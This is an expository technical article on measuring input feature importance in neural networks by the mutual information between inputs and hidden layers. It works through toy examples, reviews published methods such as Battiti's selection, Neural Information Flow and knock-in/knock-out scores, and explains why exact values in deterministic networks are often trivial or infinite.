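# Mutual information between inputs and hidden layers as a measure of feature importance

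## Mutual information, hidden layers and three meanings of importance

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a prediction by passing them through layers of simple units, whose weights are learned from examples. Someone who has trained a network on forty weather measurements usually wants to know which ones matter. This is rarely clear from the weights, because every input feeds many units and every unit mixes many inputs. One family of methods therefore ranks the inputs by estimating how much information the activations of a hidden layer (any layer between the inputs and the output) carry about each one. This information is measured by the mutual information I(X_i;H), where X_i is one input and H is the vector of the layer's activations.

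Mutual information is an appealing measure of feature importance because it detects any statistical dependence, linear or nonlinear, and can be expressed in bits whatever the input's units. It is less clear whether a high value means that an input is important, partly because people use "important" to mean different things.

### A hidden layer as a function of the input

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, give the usual form of a layer as h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k). The layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each unit, and passes each result through a fixed function σ. The weights are fixed after training, so in an ordinary network H is a deterministic function of the input vector X, and the same input always produces the same activations. All the randomness in I(X_i;H) therefore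 comes from which inputs occur in the data, and the same network can produce different scores on a different population of inputs.

A toy network, invented here for illustration, can be worked out by hand. Its inputs X_1 and X_2 are independent fair coin flips. Hidden unit H_1 equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and H_2 equals 1 only if both are. The output is H_1 − H_2, which equals 1 exactly when the inputs differ. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). The target Y is also the XOR of the inputs, so the network makes no errors.

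| X_1 | X_2 | H_1 | H_2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete variable A, S(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), is its average uncertainty in bits. Most textbooks write entropy as H, but here H denotes the layer, so we use S. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, and a constant has 0 bits. Unit H_1 is on in three cases out of four, so S(H_1) = 0.811 bits.

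Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty from learning another variable: I(A;B) = S(A) − S(A|B), where S(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains in A once B is known. The equivalent formula S(A) + S(B) − S(A,B) shows that the order of A and B doesn't matter. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* prove that mutual information is zero only if A and B are independent and that, for discrete variables, it never exceeds the smaller of the two entropies. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums, and mutual information can then be infinite in a deterministic network.

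If X_1 is 1, the hidden unit H_1 is on. If X_1 is 0, H_1 copies X_2, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(X_1;H_1) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The lecture notes use the same "or" function to show that learning X_1 = 0 raises the uncertainty about H_1 from 0.811 bits to 1, which is possible because the uncertainty only has to fall on average.

The whole layer carries more information about X_1. If the pattern is (0,0), X_1 must be 0, and if it is (1,1), X_1 must be 1. The pattern (1,0) occurs half the time and leaves X_1 equally likely to be 0 or 1. So I(X_1;H) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

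Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = S(A|C) − S(A|B,C), is the information A and B share once C is known. Anyone who knows X_2 can read X_1 from the toy layer, using H_1 if X_2 is 0 and H_2 if X_2 is 1, so I(X_1;H|X_2) is 1 bit, twice the unconditional value. The difference is larger at the output, since X_1 shares 0 bits with the output unconditionally and 1 bit given X_2. Information that several inputs supply only together is called synergy. Redundancy, where several inputs each supply the same information, lowers the conditional value instead. If X_2 were always a copy of X_1, then I(X_1;H|X_2) would be zero for every layer.

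### Invariance, the chain rule and data processing

If ψ and φ are invertible, I(ψ(A);φ(B)) = I(A;B). Converting an input from Celsius to Fahrenheit therefore doesn't change the mutual information, and neither does doubling every activation or reordering the hidden units. Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, considered this a major advantage over methods such as principal component analysis, whose results can change with the units of measurement.

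It has a drawback, though. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) point out in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that, for a deterministic function, mutual information is insensitive to the function's complexity, since randomly permuting the input patterns leaves the mutual information unchanged. A layer that scrambled an input invertibly, but made it practically impossible to decode, would therefore score as high on that input as a layer that copied it.

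The chain rule splits the information that several inputs jointly carry about a layer into steps: I(X_1,X_2;H) = I(X_1;H) + I(X_2;H|X_1). In the toy network this gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 bits, which equals S(H) because a deterministic layer has no uncertainty left once the whole input is known. The two individual scores add up to only 1 bit, a third less than the total. With duplicated inputs the sum would instead exceed the total, because each copy would score 1 bit even if the layer held only a single bit. The scores I(X_i;H) therefore don't divide the layer's information among the inputs, and they can't by themselves support a statement such as "this input accounts for 20% of the layer's information".

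By the data processing inequality, if A affects C only through B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). The chain rule expands I(A;B,C) either as I(A;B) + I(A;C|B) or as I(A;C) + I(A;B|C). The inequality follows because I(A;C|B) is zero (C provides no further information about A once B is known) and I(A;B|C) cannot be negative.

In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's activations, later layers cannot gain information about any input. In the toy network, the information about X_1 falls from 1 bit at the input to 0.5 bits in the hidden layer and 0 at the output. Tishby and Zaslavsky likewise conclude that later layers cannot recover information about the target Y that an earlier layer has lost. The inequality holds for the true values, but estimates can violate it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, mention an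 analysis of the image classifier VGG16 in which the inequality held at all but one layer. VGG16 has no connections that bypass layers, so the exception must come from the estimator.

### Information, use and cause

The toy output already shows that importance is slippery. It shares no information with X_1 alone, and yet flipping X_1 always flips it. Three claims need separating:

- The layer carries information about an input, which is what I(X_i;H) measures.
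- The network's output depends on that input: changing it, with the other inputs held fixed, would change some prediction.
- The quantity behind the input is a cause, or a physical driver, of the target, so that altering it in the world would alter Y.

Suppose a network predicts whether a kiosk will sell out of ice cream from two yes/no inputs: whether the day is hot, and whether most passers-by wear sunglasses. Half the days are hot, and most passers-by wear sunglasses on 90% of hot days and 10% of other days. The trained network passes the sunglasses input through to a one-unit hidden layer and multiplies the temperature input by zero. The layer then carries 1 bit about sunglasses and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about temperature, even though changing the temperature input alone never alters a prediction. In reality, temperature affects ice cream sales and sunglasses don't. Ranking the inputs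 by I(X_i;H) puts sunglasses first, which correctly reflects what the network's predictions depend on but not what causes the sales.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, analyse the extreme version, where the function is f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 and X_2 always equals X_1. Anyone who observes X_2 knows the output exactly, even though setting X_2 by hand has no effect on it. The paper is about Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among the inputs, but the distinction between observing and intervening also applies to hidden layers. They also insist on separating two causal questions, because the inputs trivially cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations among the real things those inputs describe.

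A recent formal treatment comes from Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, who define each kind of importance by what it would take for an input to have none:

- Statistical: I(X_i;Y) is zero, or, in a conditional version, X_i shares no information with Y given all the other inputs.
- Functional: one can write the prediction function without X_i.
- Predictive: leaving X_i out does not raise the lowest error that a given class of models can reach.
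- Causal: setting X_i to different values leaves the distribution of Y unchanged.

None of these is I(X_i;H), so a user of information scores has to build a bridge to whichever one is of interest.

Their examples show how the kinds of importance can differ. If X_1 and X_2 are identical and the prediction is their average, each has zero conditional information about Y, although the function depends on both. If X causes M and M causes Y, then X causes Y but adds no information about it once M is known. Raskutti and colleagues also prove when some of the kinds coincide. Conditional information and functional dependence coincide if Y is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the inputs and each input still varies freely when the others are fixed. Plain statistical dependence and causation coincide when the values of X_i come from a randomised experiment, which is seldom true of observational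 data.

Other recent work gives the same warning. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), which measures mutual information between the hidden states of different AI agents, stresses that the quantity is "observational rather than directly causal". According to *Feature salience* (2026), machine learning models and post-hoc explanation methods typically cannot distinguish inputs that cause the target from inputs that the target causes or that merely share a cause with it.

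### From choosing inputs to looking inside the network

Battiti's 1994 method ranked inputs before the network was built. It scored each input X_i by I(X_i;Y), the information the input carries about the class Y that the network would have to predict. Ideally one would pick the group of inputs that jointly carries the most information about Y, but Battiti judged this hopeless because an efficient algorithm of the time needed samples "in the millions" once the group had more than three or four members. The method instead selects inputs greedily, starting with the highest-scoring one and repeatedly adding the one for which I(X_i;Y) minus a penalty is largest. The penalty is β times the sum of the candidate's mutual information with each input already chosen. Values of β between 0.5 and 1 suited many tasks.

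One of Battiti's test cases has four binary inputs, A to D. The answer is "true" whenever A and B are both on, and also for one exceptional pattern that involves all four inputs. A and B each have 0.124 bits of mutual information with the answer, while C and D each have 0.013, which matches the intuition that the rule matters more than the exception. On a sonar task with 60 inputs, networks trained on the six inputs the algorithm chose classified 75.1% of test cases correctly, compared with 68.1% for six random inputs and 86.5% for all 60. With 18 inputs, the algorithm's choice was barely better than a random one (79.2% against 78.5%), because neighbouring inputs contain largely the same information.

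Battiti noted that an informative set of inputs is necessary for a good classifier but not sufficient, because the network may not use them well. This limit applies equally to later methods. Another problem is that a ranking by I(X_i;Y) puts both XOR inputs at the bottom, because each alone has zero information about Y.

Two decades later Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed applying the measurement inside the network. Their "information plane" plots each layer's information about the whole input, I(X;H), against its information about the target, I(H;Y). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby then made such plots during training. Their networks had 12 binary inputs, which gave 4,096 possible patterns, and they divided each unit's activation into 30 equal intervals so that they could count frequencies. Over 50 random starts, the layers first gained information about Y and then, for most of training, lost information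 about X. They called this second phase compression, and researchers still dispute whether it is a general feature of training. Spiridonov and colleagues note that results in this line of work depend heavily on the estimator.

The plots treat the whole layer as one variable and the whole input as another, so they don't show which of the 12 inputs a layer retains information about. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that very different networks ended up at nearly the same point on the plane, and concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless".

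Three similar-looking expressions are easy to confuse. I(X_i;Y) depends only on the data, so it is the same whatever network one trains. I(X;H) has one value for a whole layer. I(X_i;H), which the rankings use, has one value for each combination of input and layer. In the toy network, the three are 0, 1.5 and 0.5 bits, respectively.

I(X_i;H) does not include the target Y. Y shapes the layer through training, but a layer with random weights may also have high scores. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed that even random weights keep most of the information about X in the lower layers of their networks. They measured I(X;H), not scores for single inputs, but the uncertainty left about X_i cannot exceed the uncertainty left about the whole of X. An untrained layer that preserves nearly all the information about X therefore preserves nearly all the information about every X_i, whether or not that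 input is relevant to Y.

Soon afterwards, *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2019) moved from the whole input to single inputs by replacing I(X;H) with I(X_i;Q_k), where Q_k can be one hidden unit or one output class.

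## Ways of scoring an input by the information a hidden layer carries about it

Researchers who score inputs in this way still have to decide which two quantities to compare. The hidden side can be the whole layer or a single unit. The input side can be one input alone, or one input given all the others. These choices look technical, but they can reverse a ranking. (Related methods compare hidden variables with physical quantities that are not inputs at all, or, like the distributed information bottleneck, give each input its own noisy channel during training.)

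### One input against the whole layer

The most direct score is I(X_i;H). To compute it, one runs the trained network on a sample of data, records X_i and the full vector of activations for each case, and estimates how far the two are from being independent. Gu (2021), in *Explaining Representation by Mutual Information*, writes the score as

I(X_i;H) = E[KL(p(h|x_i) ‖ p(h))]

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula compares the distribution of activations when X_i has a particular value with their overall distribution, and averages the divergence over the values of X_i.

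Nobody knows these distributions for a real network, so Gu uses InfoNCE, which trains a small extra network to tell genuine pairs of input and activations from mismatched ones. How well it does this gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Gu could not apply this method to single pixels, which have only one or three numbers each, so the published version uses activations from an early layer instead, each of which summarises a patch of the image. The heat maps therefore compare two hidden layers, although Gu lays them over the original picture.

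Gu tried the method on a network that classifies birds from one example photograph per class. The final layer carried information about almost the whole bird, though less about the chest, and about irrelevant details such as branches. When Gu trained a mask to keep as little information as possible while preserving the classification, only small areas such as the beak and distinctive feathers remained. So the layer seems to carry much more information than the classification needs. The evidence is weak, though, because Gu judged the maps by eye and describes the estimator used for the masked version as "very inaccurate".

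In language models, the inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimates the mutual information between a token and the vector the network computes at that token's position in each layer. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), which adapts the method to an older type of language network, collects up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words. It groups similar input vectors and similar hidden vectors into separate sets of clusters, then counts how often each input cluster occurs together with each hidden cluster.

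In a model trained to predict the next token, information about the current token fell with depth. In a model trained to fill in missing tokens, it fell and then rose again in the top two layers. The rise is consistent with the data processing inequality because each position's vector depends on every position in the layer below, while the score uses only one. The score averages over many different words, so it can be used to compare layers but not to rank inputs.

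I(X_i;H) is an average over the data, so it can't explain how a layer treats one particular photograph or sentence. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, define an information-based measure of how intermediate layers use each input word. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) scores each pixel by the entropy of the largest random noise that can be added to it while the layer's activations stay close to their original values. This entropy is log σ_i + ½ log(2πe), where σ_i is the noise's standard deviation, so doubling σ_i adds one bit. A high value means that the layer has discarded the pixel's details, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to I(X_i;H).

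The two can also disagree about which inputs matter, because the noise is independent for each pixel. The kiosk network multiplies its temperature input by zero, so unlimited noise could be added to that input without changing the layer, and under the noise measure it would count as completely discarded. But I(X_i;H) for temperature is 0.531 bits, because temperature is correlated with the sunglasses input, which the network does use.

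### One input against one unit

I(X_i;H_j) is easier to estimate than the whole-layer score because it involves only two numbers per case. In *An interpretable deep learning framework identifies proteomic drivers of Alzheimer's disease*, Panizza and Cerione (2024) applied it to the levels of 1,080 proteins in brain samples from 559 people with and without Alzheimer's. They trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They then averaged the middle layers of ten autoencoders to get seven hidden units to interpret.

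They estimated the mutual information I(X_i;H_j) for all 7,560 pairs of protein and hidden unit. Then they shuffled one protein's values among the 559 people, ran the data through the network again, and measured the mutual information between each unit's old and new activations. A low score means that the shuffling disrupted the unit's activations. They repeated this 20 times for each protein. A protein counted as important for a unit if its I(X_i;H_j) was in the top 40%, its median shuffling score was in the bottom 30%, and that score varied from one shuffle to the next.

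Shuffling compensates for a weakness of mutual information. If the network does not use a protein that is correlated with one it does use, I(X_i;H_j) may be high, but shuffling the unused protein does not change the unit's values. However, requiring both conditions can exclude inputs that the unit depends on. A unit that computes the XOR of two inputs shares no information with either one alone, so both would fail the mutual information test, even though shuffling either would completely scramble the unit's values.

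The top proteins for each unit had more known interactions with one another than proteins in random sets of similar size did. This is a fairly easy test, since any method that groups proteins whose levels rise and fall together would probably pass it.

Adding up an input's scores for all the units in a layer gives one number per input. Averaging gives the same ranking, because it divides every total by the same number of units. The total can be too high or too low. In the toy network, X_1 shares 0.311 bits with each of the two hidden units, for a sum of 0.623 bits, but the layer as a whole carries only 0.5 bits about X_1 because the information in the two units partly overlaps. If ten units all copied one coin flip, their scores would add up to 10 bits, although the flip has only one bit of entropy.

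The sum is too low when units are informative only in combination. Suppose H_1 = X_1 XOR X_2 and H_2 = X_2, where the inputs are independent fair coin flips. Neither unit alone carries any information about X_1, so the sum is zero, but the two together determine X_1.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes similar problems with a related measure, the information that a single unit carries about the class. If two units always have the same informative activation, both get high scores, even though one is redundant. The paper recommends splitting a layer's information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. It suggests that unique information may deserve more weight than synergistic information in deep layers, and perhaps less in shallow ones.

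Another option is to measure the information an input carries about the network's output instead of a hidden layer. *Transfer learning efficiently maps bone marrow cell types from mouse to human* uses a network that assigns cells to types according to which genes are on or off. The paper scores each gene by the mutual information between the gene's state and the network's probability for a given cell type, after dividing the probabilities into three equal intervals. For a simpler model with no hidden layer, it uses the weights as importance scores.

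### One input given all the others

The leave-one-out score is the information about the layer that disappears when X_i is left out of the input. If X_-i stands for all the inputs except X_i, the score is I(X;H) − I(X_-i;H). The chain rule gives

I(X;H) = I(X_-i;H) + I(X_i;H|X_-i)

so the leave-one-out score equals the conditional mutual information I(X_i;H|X_-i).

If the network is deterministic and the variables are discrete, the whole input determines the layer's activations, so the score simplifies to S(H|X_-i), the uncertainty about the layer that remains once all the other inputs are known. If the layer ignores X_i, the other inputs determine H completely and the score is zero. Unlike a positive I(X_i;H), a positive true score therefore proves that the layer depends on X_i. In the kiosk network, the leave-one-out scores are 0.469 bits for sunglasses and 0 for temperature.

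A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the layer may ignore the input, or the input may never vary in the data once the other inputs are fixed.

Timme (2025), in *Reducing maladaptive behavior in neuropsychiatric disorders using network modification*, used a version of this score for single units. The study simulates an animal controlled by a network with four inputs, three hidden units and four outputs. The inputs signal immediate danger, food, alcohol, and a risk attached to eating or drinking, and the network chooses to escape, eat, drink or wait. Timme trained 1,000 networks to drink alcohol despite the risk and 1,000 to wait instead. The score for input i and unit j is

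[I(X;H_j) − I(X_-i;H_j)] / S(H_j)

Timme sorted each unit's activations into four bins containing equal numbers of cases. This gives every unit an entropy of about log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so dividing the scores by the entropy roughly halves them all and hardly changes their order. More importantly, only six of the 16 possible input combinations occurred, so three inputs sometimes determine the fourth, and those cases add nothing to the fourth input's score.

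Timme also silenced each unit by fixing its activation at zero. Silencing unit 1 mainly impaired escaping, unit 2 eating, and unit 3 drinking. The information measures indicated the same roles, but Timme had numbered the units according to their information about the outputs, which makes the agreement less impressive. The agreement also concerns the roles of units and doesn't directly test a ranking of inputs. Most units carried some information about every input, and Timme warns that the roles were not clearly separated.

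A low score can mark an input that the network ought to be using. In the networks that drank despite the risk, unit 3 carried very little information about the risk input. Timme searched for a single weight that could be changed to stop the drinking without side effects, and the best candidate was the weight connecting the risk input to unit 3.

The leave-one-out score is practical here because there are only four inputs, each either on or off. With forty continuous weather measurements, leaving one out would still give almost every case a unique combination of the other 39. Simple counting would then make it look as if those 39 completely determined the layer, and every input would score zero. Battiti compared inputs individually and in pairs to avoid this kind of problem.

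### Neural Information Flow

*On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, by Brian Davis, Umang Bhatt and colleagues, introduces Neural Information Flow (NIF), a method meant to follow information through the whole network. NIF treats the network as a graph and labels each link with an estimate of the mutual information between the two units it joins. The estimates come from three existing methods, KSG, EDGE and MINE. To score an input for a given output class, NIF multiplies the estimates along each path from the input to the class, then adds up the products.

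Information theory gives no reason to expect this calculation to measure the information that reaches the output. Here is a counterexample constructed for illustration. Let X_1 and X_2 be independent fair coin flips, and let H_1 = X_1 + X_2 and H_2 = X_1. The output is H_1 − H_2, which is just X_2. With exact mutual information on every link, the paths have these values:

| Path | First link (bits) | Second link (bits) | Product |
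|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 → H_1 → output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| X_1 → H_2 → output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X_2 → H_1 → output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| X_2 → H_2 → output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both inputs score 0.25, even though the output equals X_2 and changing X_1 has no effect on it. The two contributions of X_1 to the output cancel, but the score is a sum of positive products, so its terms can't cancel.

There is also a problem with the formula for a link. As printed, it is

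NIF = I(X;Q_k) − β Σ_{j<i} I(X_i;X_j)

where Q_k is a hidden unit or output class. It resembles Battiti's formula for choosing inputs, but Battiti's first term is the information that one particular input carries about the class. The first term here involves the whole input vector X, so it is the same for every input. Only the second term, which penalises redundancy, can separate the inputs, and it depends on the data and not on the network. If one applied the formula literally, the inputs would come out in the same order for every hidden unit, whether or not anyone had trained the network. The input in the first column of the data file would have no penalty, so no other input could beat it, and rearranging the columns could change the ranking.

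The penalty is also tiny. Davis and colleagues set β to 0.0005, whereas Battiti recommended values at least a thousand times larger. An exact copy of a fair coin flip would lose only 0.0005 bits from its score, which is probably much less than the error in the estimates.

This is most likely a misprint for I(X_i;Q_k), since the paper's stated aim is to recover that quantity. With that correction, NIF for a link is almost identical to the ordinary single-unit score. The paper's network diagrams and image results use a different formula, which estimates "pointwise" mutual information for a pair of units in one example and has no redundancy term. Pointwise values can be negative, although their true average can't be, so multiplying two negative links in a row would give a positive path.

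Davis and colleagues tested NIF on small networks that were over 96% accurate on two standard datasets, Iris (identifying flower species from four measurements) and Banknote (detecting forged banknotes). In one network, NIF identified three of the five units in the last hidden layer as central, and the other two had zero activation. At first, setting links with low NIF to zero reduced accuracy only slightly. These are reasonable results for links and hidden units, though finding units with zero activation doesn't require information theory.

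The test of input scores uses a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It compares the "raw" mutual information between inputs and output classes with three sets of scores, from NIF, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), and integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference input. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

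The statistic is 0.25 for integrated gradients (p = 0.996), 0.75 for SHAP (p = 0.107) and 1.0 for NIF (p = 0.011).

In Davis and colleagues' results, integrated gradients matches the raw mutual information most closely. NIF has the largest possible gap, and its p-value is low enough to reject a shared distribution at the usual 5% level. Davis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that NIF performs best and that its scores probably come from the same distribution as the raw mutual information.

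All three p-values match, to within rounding, those that the usual large-sample approximation gives for two sets of four numbers each, according to a calculation made for this report. Iris and Banknote have four inputs, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the table may not describe MNIST pixels at all. The test is also unsuitable for rankings because it ignores which score belongs to which input, so a method could assign the right scores to the wrong inputs and still match perfectly.

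### Knocking blocks of inputs in and out

Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks*, score groups of inputs, such as all of a patient's genetic data. In their networks, each block of inputs has its own branch. A hidden layer joins the branches, and further layers turn the result into a prediction. The "knock-in" score for a block works as follows:

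1. Record the average activation of every unit in the joining layer over the training data.
2. For each case, keep the activations that come from the chosen block and replace all the others with their averages.
3. Pass this altered layer through the rest of the network to get a "pseudo-output".
4. Sort the real outputs and the pseudo-outputs into ℓ bins of equal width, estimate their mutual information, and divide it by log₂ ℓ, its upper bound.

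A high score means the block alone is enough to recover most of the network's output. The "knock-out" score instead replaces only the chosen block's activations with averages and subtracts the resulting fraction from 1, so a block scores highly if the output changes a lot without it.

Neither score estimates the information that the joining layer carries about a block, because the mutual information is between two outputs and replacing activations with averages is an intervention. If the later layers make no use of a block, its knock-in score is zero, however much information the joining layer carries about it.

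Both scores lie between 0 and 1, but reading them as percentages would be misleading. If the output is a yes/no answer and there are ten bins, the output has at most 1 bit of entropy. A block that completely determines the output therefore scores at most 1/log₂ 10 ≈ 0.30 for knock-in, and a block that makes no difference scores at least 0.70 for knock-out. This doesn't affect the ranking of blocks within one network.

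Jenul and colleagues simulated 256 inputs in eight blocks and built six target functions with known coefficients. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.85 to 0.99 for knock-in and 0.81 to 0.99 for knock-out. They defined the true order separately for each type of score, so the experiment shows that each score measures roughly what it is supposed to, but not which score a user should choose.

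Their data on 569 breast tumours show why the choice matters. The three blocks contain the averages, standard deviations and extreme values of the same ten measurements. Every method ranked the extreme values first. According to earlier work, the averages largely repeat information in the extreme values, while the standard deviations are not very informative. Only knock-in gave these two blocks different ranks. Knock-out ranked them alike because the network can do without a block if another contains the same information.

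### Exclusive or and duplicate inputs

Two one-unit layers show how far apart the scores can be. In both, X_1 and X_2 are fair coin flips.

In the first layer, the inputs are independent and H = X_1 XOR X_2. H equals X_2 when X_1 is 0 and the opposite of X_2 when X_1 is 1. Either way, H is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X_1;H) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and I(X_2;H) is 0 bits for the same reason. The two inputs together determine H, so I(X;H) = 1 bit. The leave-one-out score of each input is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

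In the second layer, H = X_1 and X_2 is always a copy of X_1. Each input alone determines H, so I(X_1;H) and I(X_2;H) are both 1 bit. The pair also has 1 bit of information about H. If either input is left out, the other still determines H, so both leave-one-out scores are 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

We can also compute the knock-in and knock-out scores by treating each input as a block and H as the output, and using two bins. If the network computes XOR as |X_1 − X_2|, replacing either input with its average, 0.5, makes the output 0.5 whatever the other input is.

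| Score for X_1 and X_2 | H = X_1 XOR X_2 | H = X_1, with X_2 a copy |
|---|---|---|
| I(X_i;H) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Knock-in | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Knock-out | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

These values are all correct, but they measure different things. I(X_i;H) measures what an input reveals about the layer on its own, and the leave-one-out score measures what it adds when all the other inputs are already known. Knock-in and knock-out measure how well the network preserves its output when it has to use averages. Two "information-based" rankings of the same inputs, reported in different papers, therefore need not agree.

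In the second layer, only the knock-in and knock-out scores distinguish the input the network uses from the one it doesn't use. A better estimator wouldn't help the other two scores, which are calculated from recorded combinations of inputs and activation. Those records, and any score calculated from them, would be the same if the network used X_2 instead of X_1 or averaged the two.

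## The true value in a deterministic network, and ways to make it finite

Computing I(X_i;H) for a real network gives an estimate, but in an ordinary deterministic network one can often work out the true value without an estimator. For many layers, the true value is either the entropy of the input or infinity, and in both cases it would be the same in an untrained network.

### Discrete inputs

Suppose a layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different activations. Someone who knew the activations could then, in principle, look up the whole input vector, including X_i. No uncertainty about X_i remains, so S(X_i|H) = 0 and

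I(X_i;H) = S(X_i) − S(X_i|H) = S(X_i)

The weights don't appear in the result. Ranking the inputs by their exact scores therefore means ranking them by their own entropies, which one could do from the data file before building a network. (This is a deduction from the definitions. The published theorems below mostly concern I(X;H), the information about the whole input.)

Suppose three of the weather inputs are the month, the wind direction in eight equally common sectors, and whether it rained yesterday, with rain on 30% of days. Their entropies are 3.58, 3 and 0.88 bits. Mutual information with any injective layer ranks them in that order, even if tomorrow's weather depends only on yesterday's rain. Recording the wind in 16 equally common sectors would raise its score to 4 bits and put it first.

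Dividing each score by S(X_i), to avoid penalizing inputs with few possible values, gives exactly 1 for every input. In an injective layer, the leave-one-out score also depends only on the data, because it equals S(X_i|X_-i), the uncertainty about the input once all the others are known.

Layers are normally injective when the inputs are discrete. For example, suppose a single unit computes H = tanh(w_1X_1 + w_2X_2), where the inputs are fair coin flips. The weighted sum can be 0, w_1, w_2 or w_1 + w_2, and tanh maps different sums to different outputs because it is strictly increasing. Two of the four values coincide only if a weight is exactly zero or the weights are equal or opposite. With w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 0.001, the unit barely responds to X_2, but each input still has exactly 1 bit of mutual information with H.

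The same argument works for any number of inputs. Two input vectors x and x′ give the same sum only if w·(x − x′) = 0, and the weights that satisfy this equation form an infinitely thin slice of the space of possible weights. A finite number of such slices has no volume, so random weights have zero probability of lying in any of them. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, state more generally that randomly projecting a finite set of distinct points into a space with fewer dimensions has zero chance of merging any two of them. Narrowing the layer therefore doesn't help. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) states that if the activation functions are injective, almost all weights give I(X;H) = S(X) even in a layer with one unit.

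This applies to the experiment that made the information plane popular, in which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh units and equally likely input patterns. Each of the 12 binary inputs therefore has an exact score of 1 bit in every hidden layer, even the one with three units, throughout training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) recalculated the whole-layer values for this model with different bin sizes. As the bins shrank, the curves converged on 12 bits. They conclude that the changes seen during training "must be due to estimation errors", because the true value cannot change.

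The toy networks in earlier sections had more interesting scores because they used on/off units or specially chosen weights.

### Continuous inputs

If X_i is continuous and can be recovered exactly from the layer, the score I(X_i;H) is infinite. For any k, we can divide the range of X_i into 2^k equally likely intervals. Knowing which interval contains X_i gives k bits, and the layer determines the interval, so I(X_i;H) is at least k bits. Since k can be arbitrarily large, all such inputs tie at infinity and the score cannot rank them.

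Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviews what this means for the whole-layer quantity I(X;H). The main result comes from Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. They prove that I(X;H) is infinite in every hidden layer, for almost every choice of weights, under two conditions:

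- At least part of the input's distribution has a density that is continuous on a compact (closed and bounded) set.
- The activation function is smooth with a slope that is always positive, like tanh and the sigmoid, or it stretches and shrinks distances only by bounded factors, like the leaky ReLU.

The theorem still holds if a layer has more units than there are inputs. Simpler proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that the activations themselves have a continuous distribution.

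Treating the cases in a finite dataset as the only possible inputs, each equally likely, makes the information finite but brings back the discrete result. Most networks give distinct cases distinct activations, so I(X;H) = log|D|, where |D| is the number of cases. For 1,024 cases, this is 10 bits for every such network.

The same problem affects single inputs. If no value of X_i occurs twice in the dataset, X_i also has entropy log|D|, so all such inputs tie. If the thermometer rounds to whole degrees and the barometer records three decimals, pressure ranks above temperature in every injective layer because fewer of its readings repeat.

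Amjad and Geiger warn against estimating mutual information from a sample when the true value is infinite, since the result depends on the estimator and the dataset. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) calls I(X;H) "vacuous" in deterministic networks because a layer can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, and mutual information gives the same weight to fine variations as to coarse ones.

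### Layers that lose information

An infinite I(X;H) doesn't mean that every I(X_i;H) is infinite. The layer's output might determine some combination of the inputs exactly without determining any single input. This happens in narrow layers with continuous inputs.

Let X_1 and X_2 be independent standard normal variables, and let H = tanh(w_1X_1 + w_2X_2). H determines the weighted sum, but X_2 acts as noise in estimating X_1. The standard formula for normal variables gives I(X_1;H) = ½ log₂(1 + w_1²/w_2²), which does depend on the weights. The table compares this with the result for coin flips.

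| Layer | Scores of X_1 and X_2, fair coins (bits) | Scores of X_1 and X_2, standard normal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One tanh unit, weights 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.66 and 0.08 |
| One tanh unit, weights 3 and 0 | 1 and 0 | ∞ and 0 |
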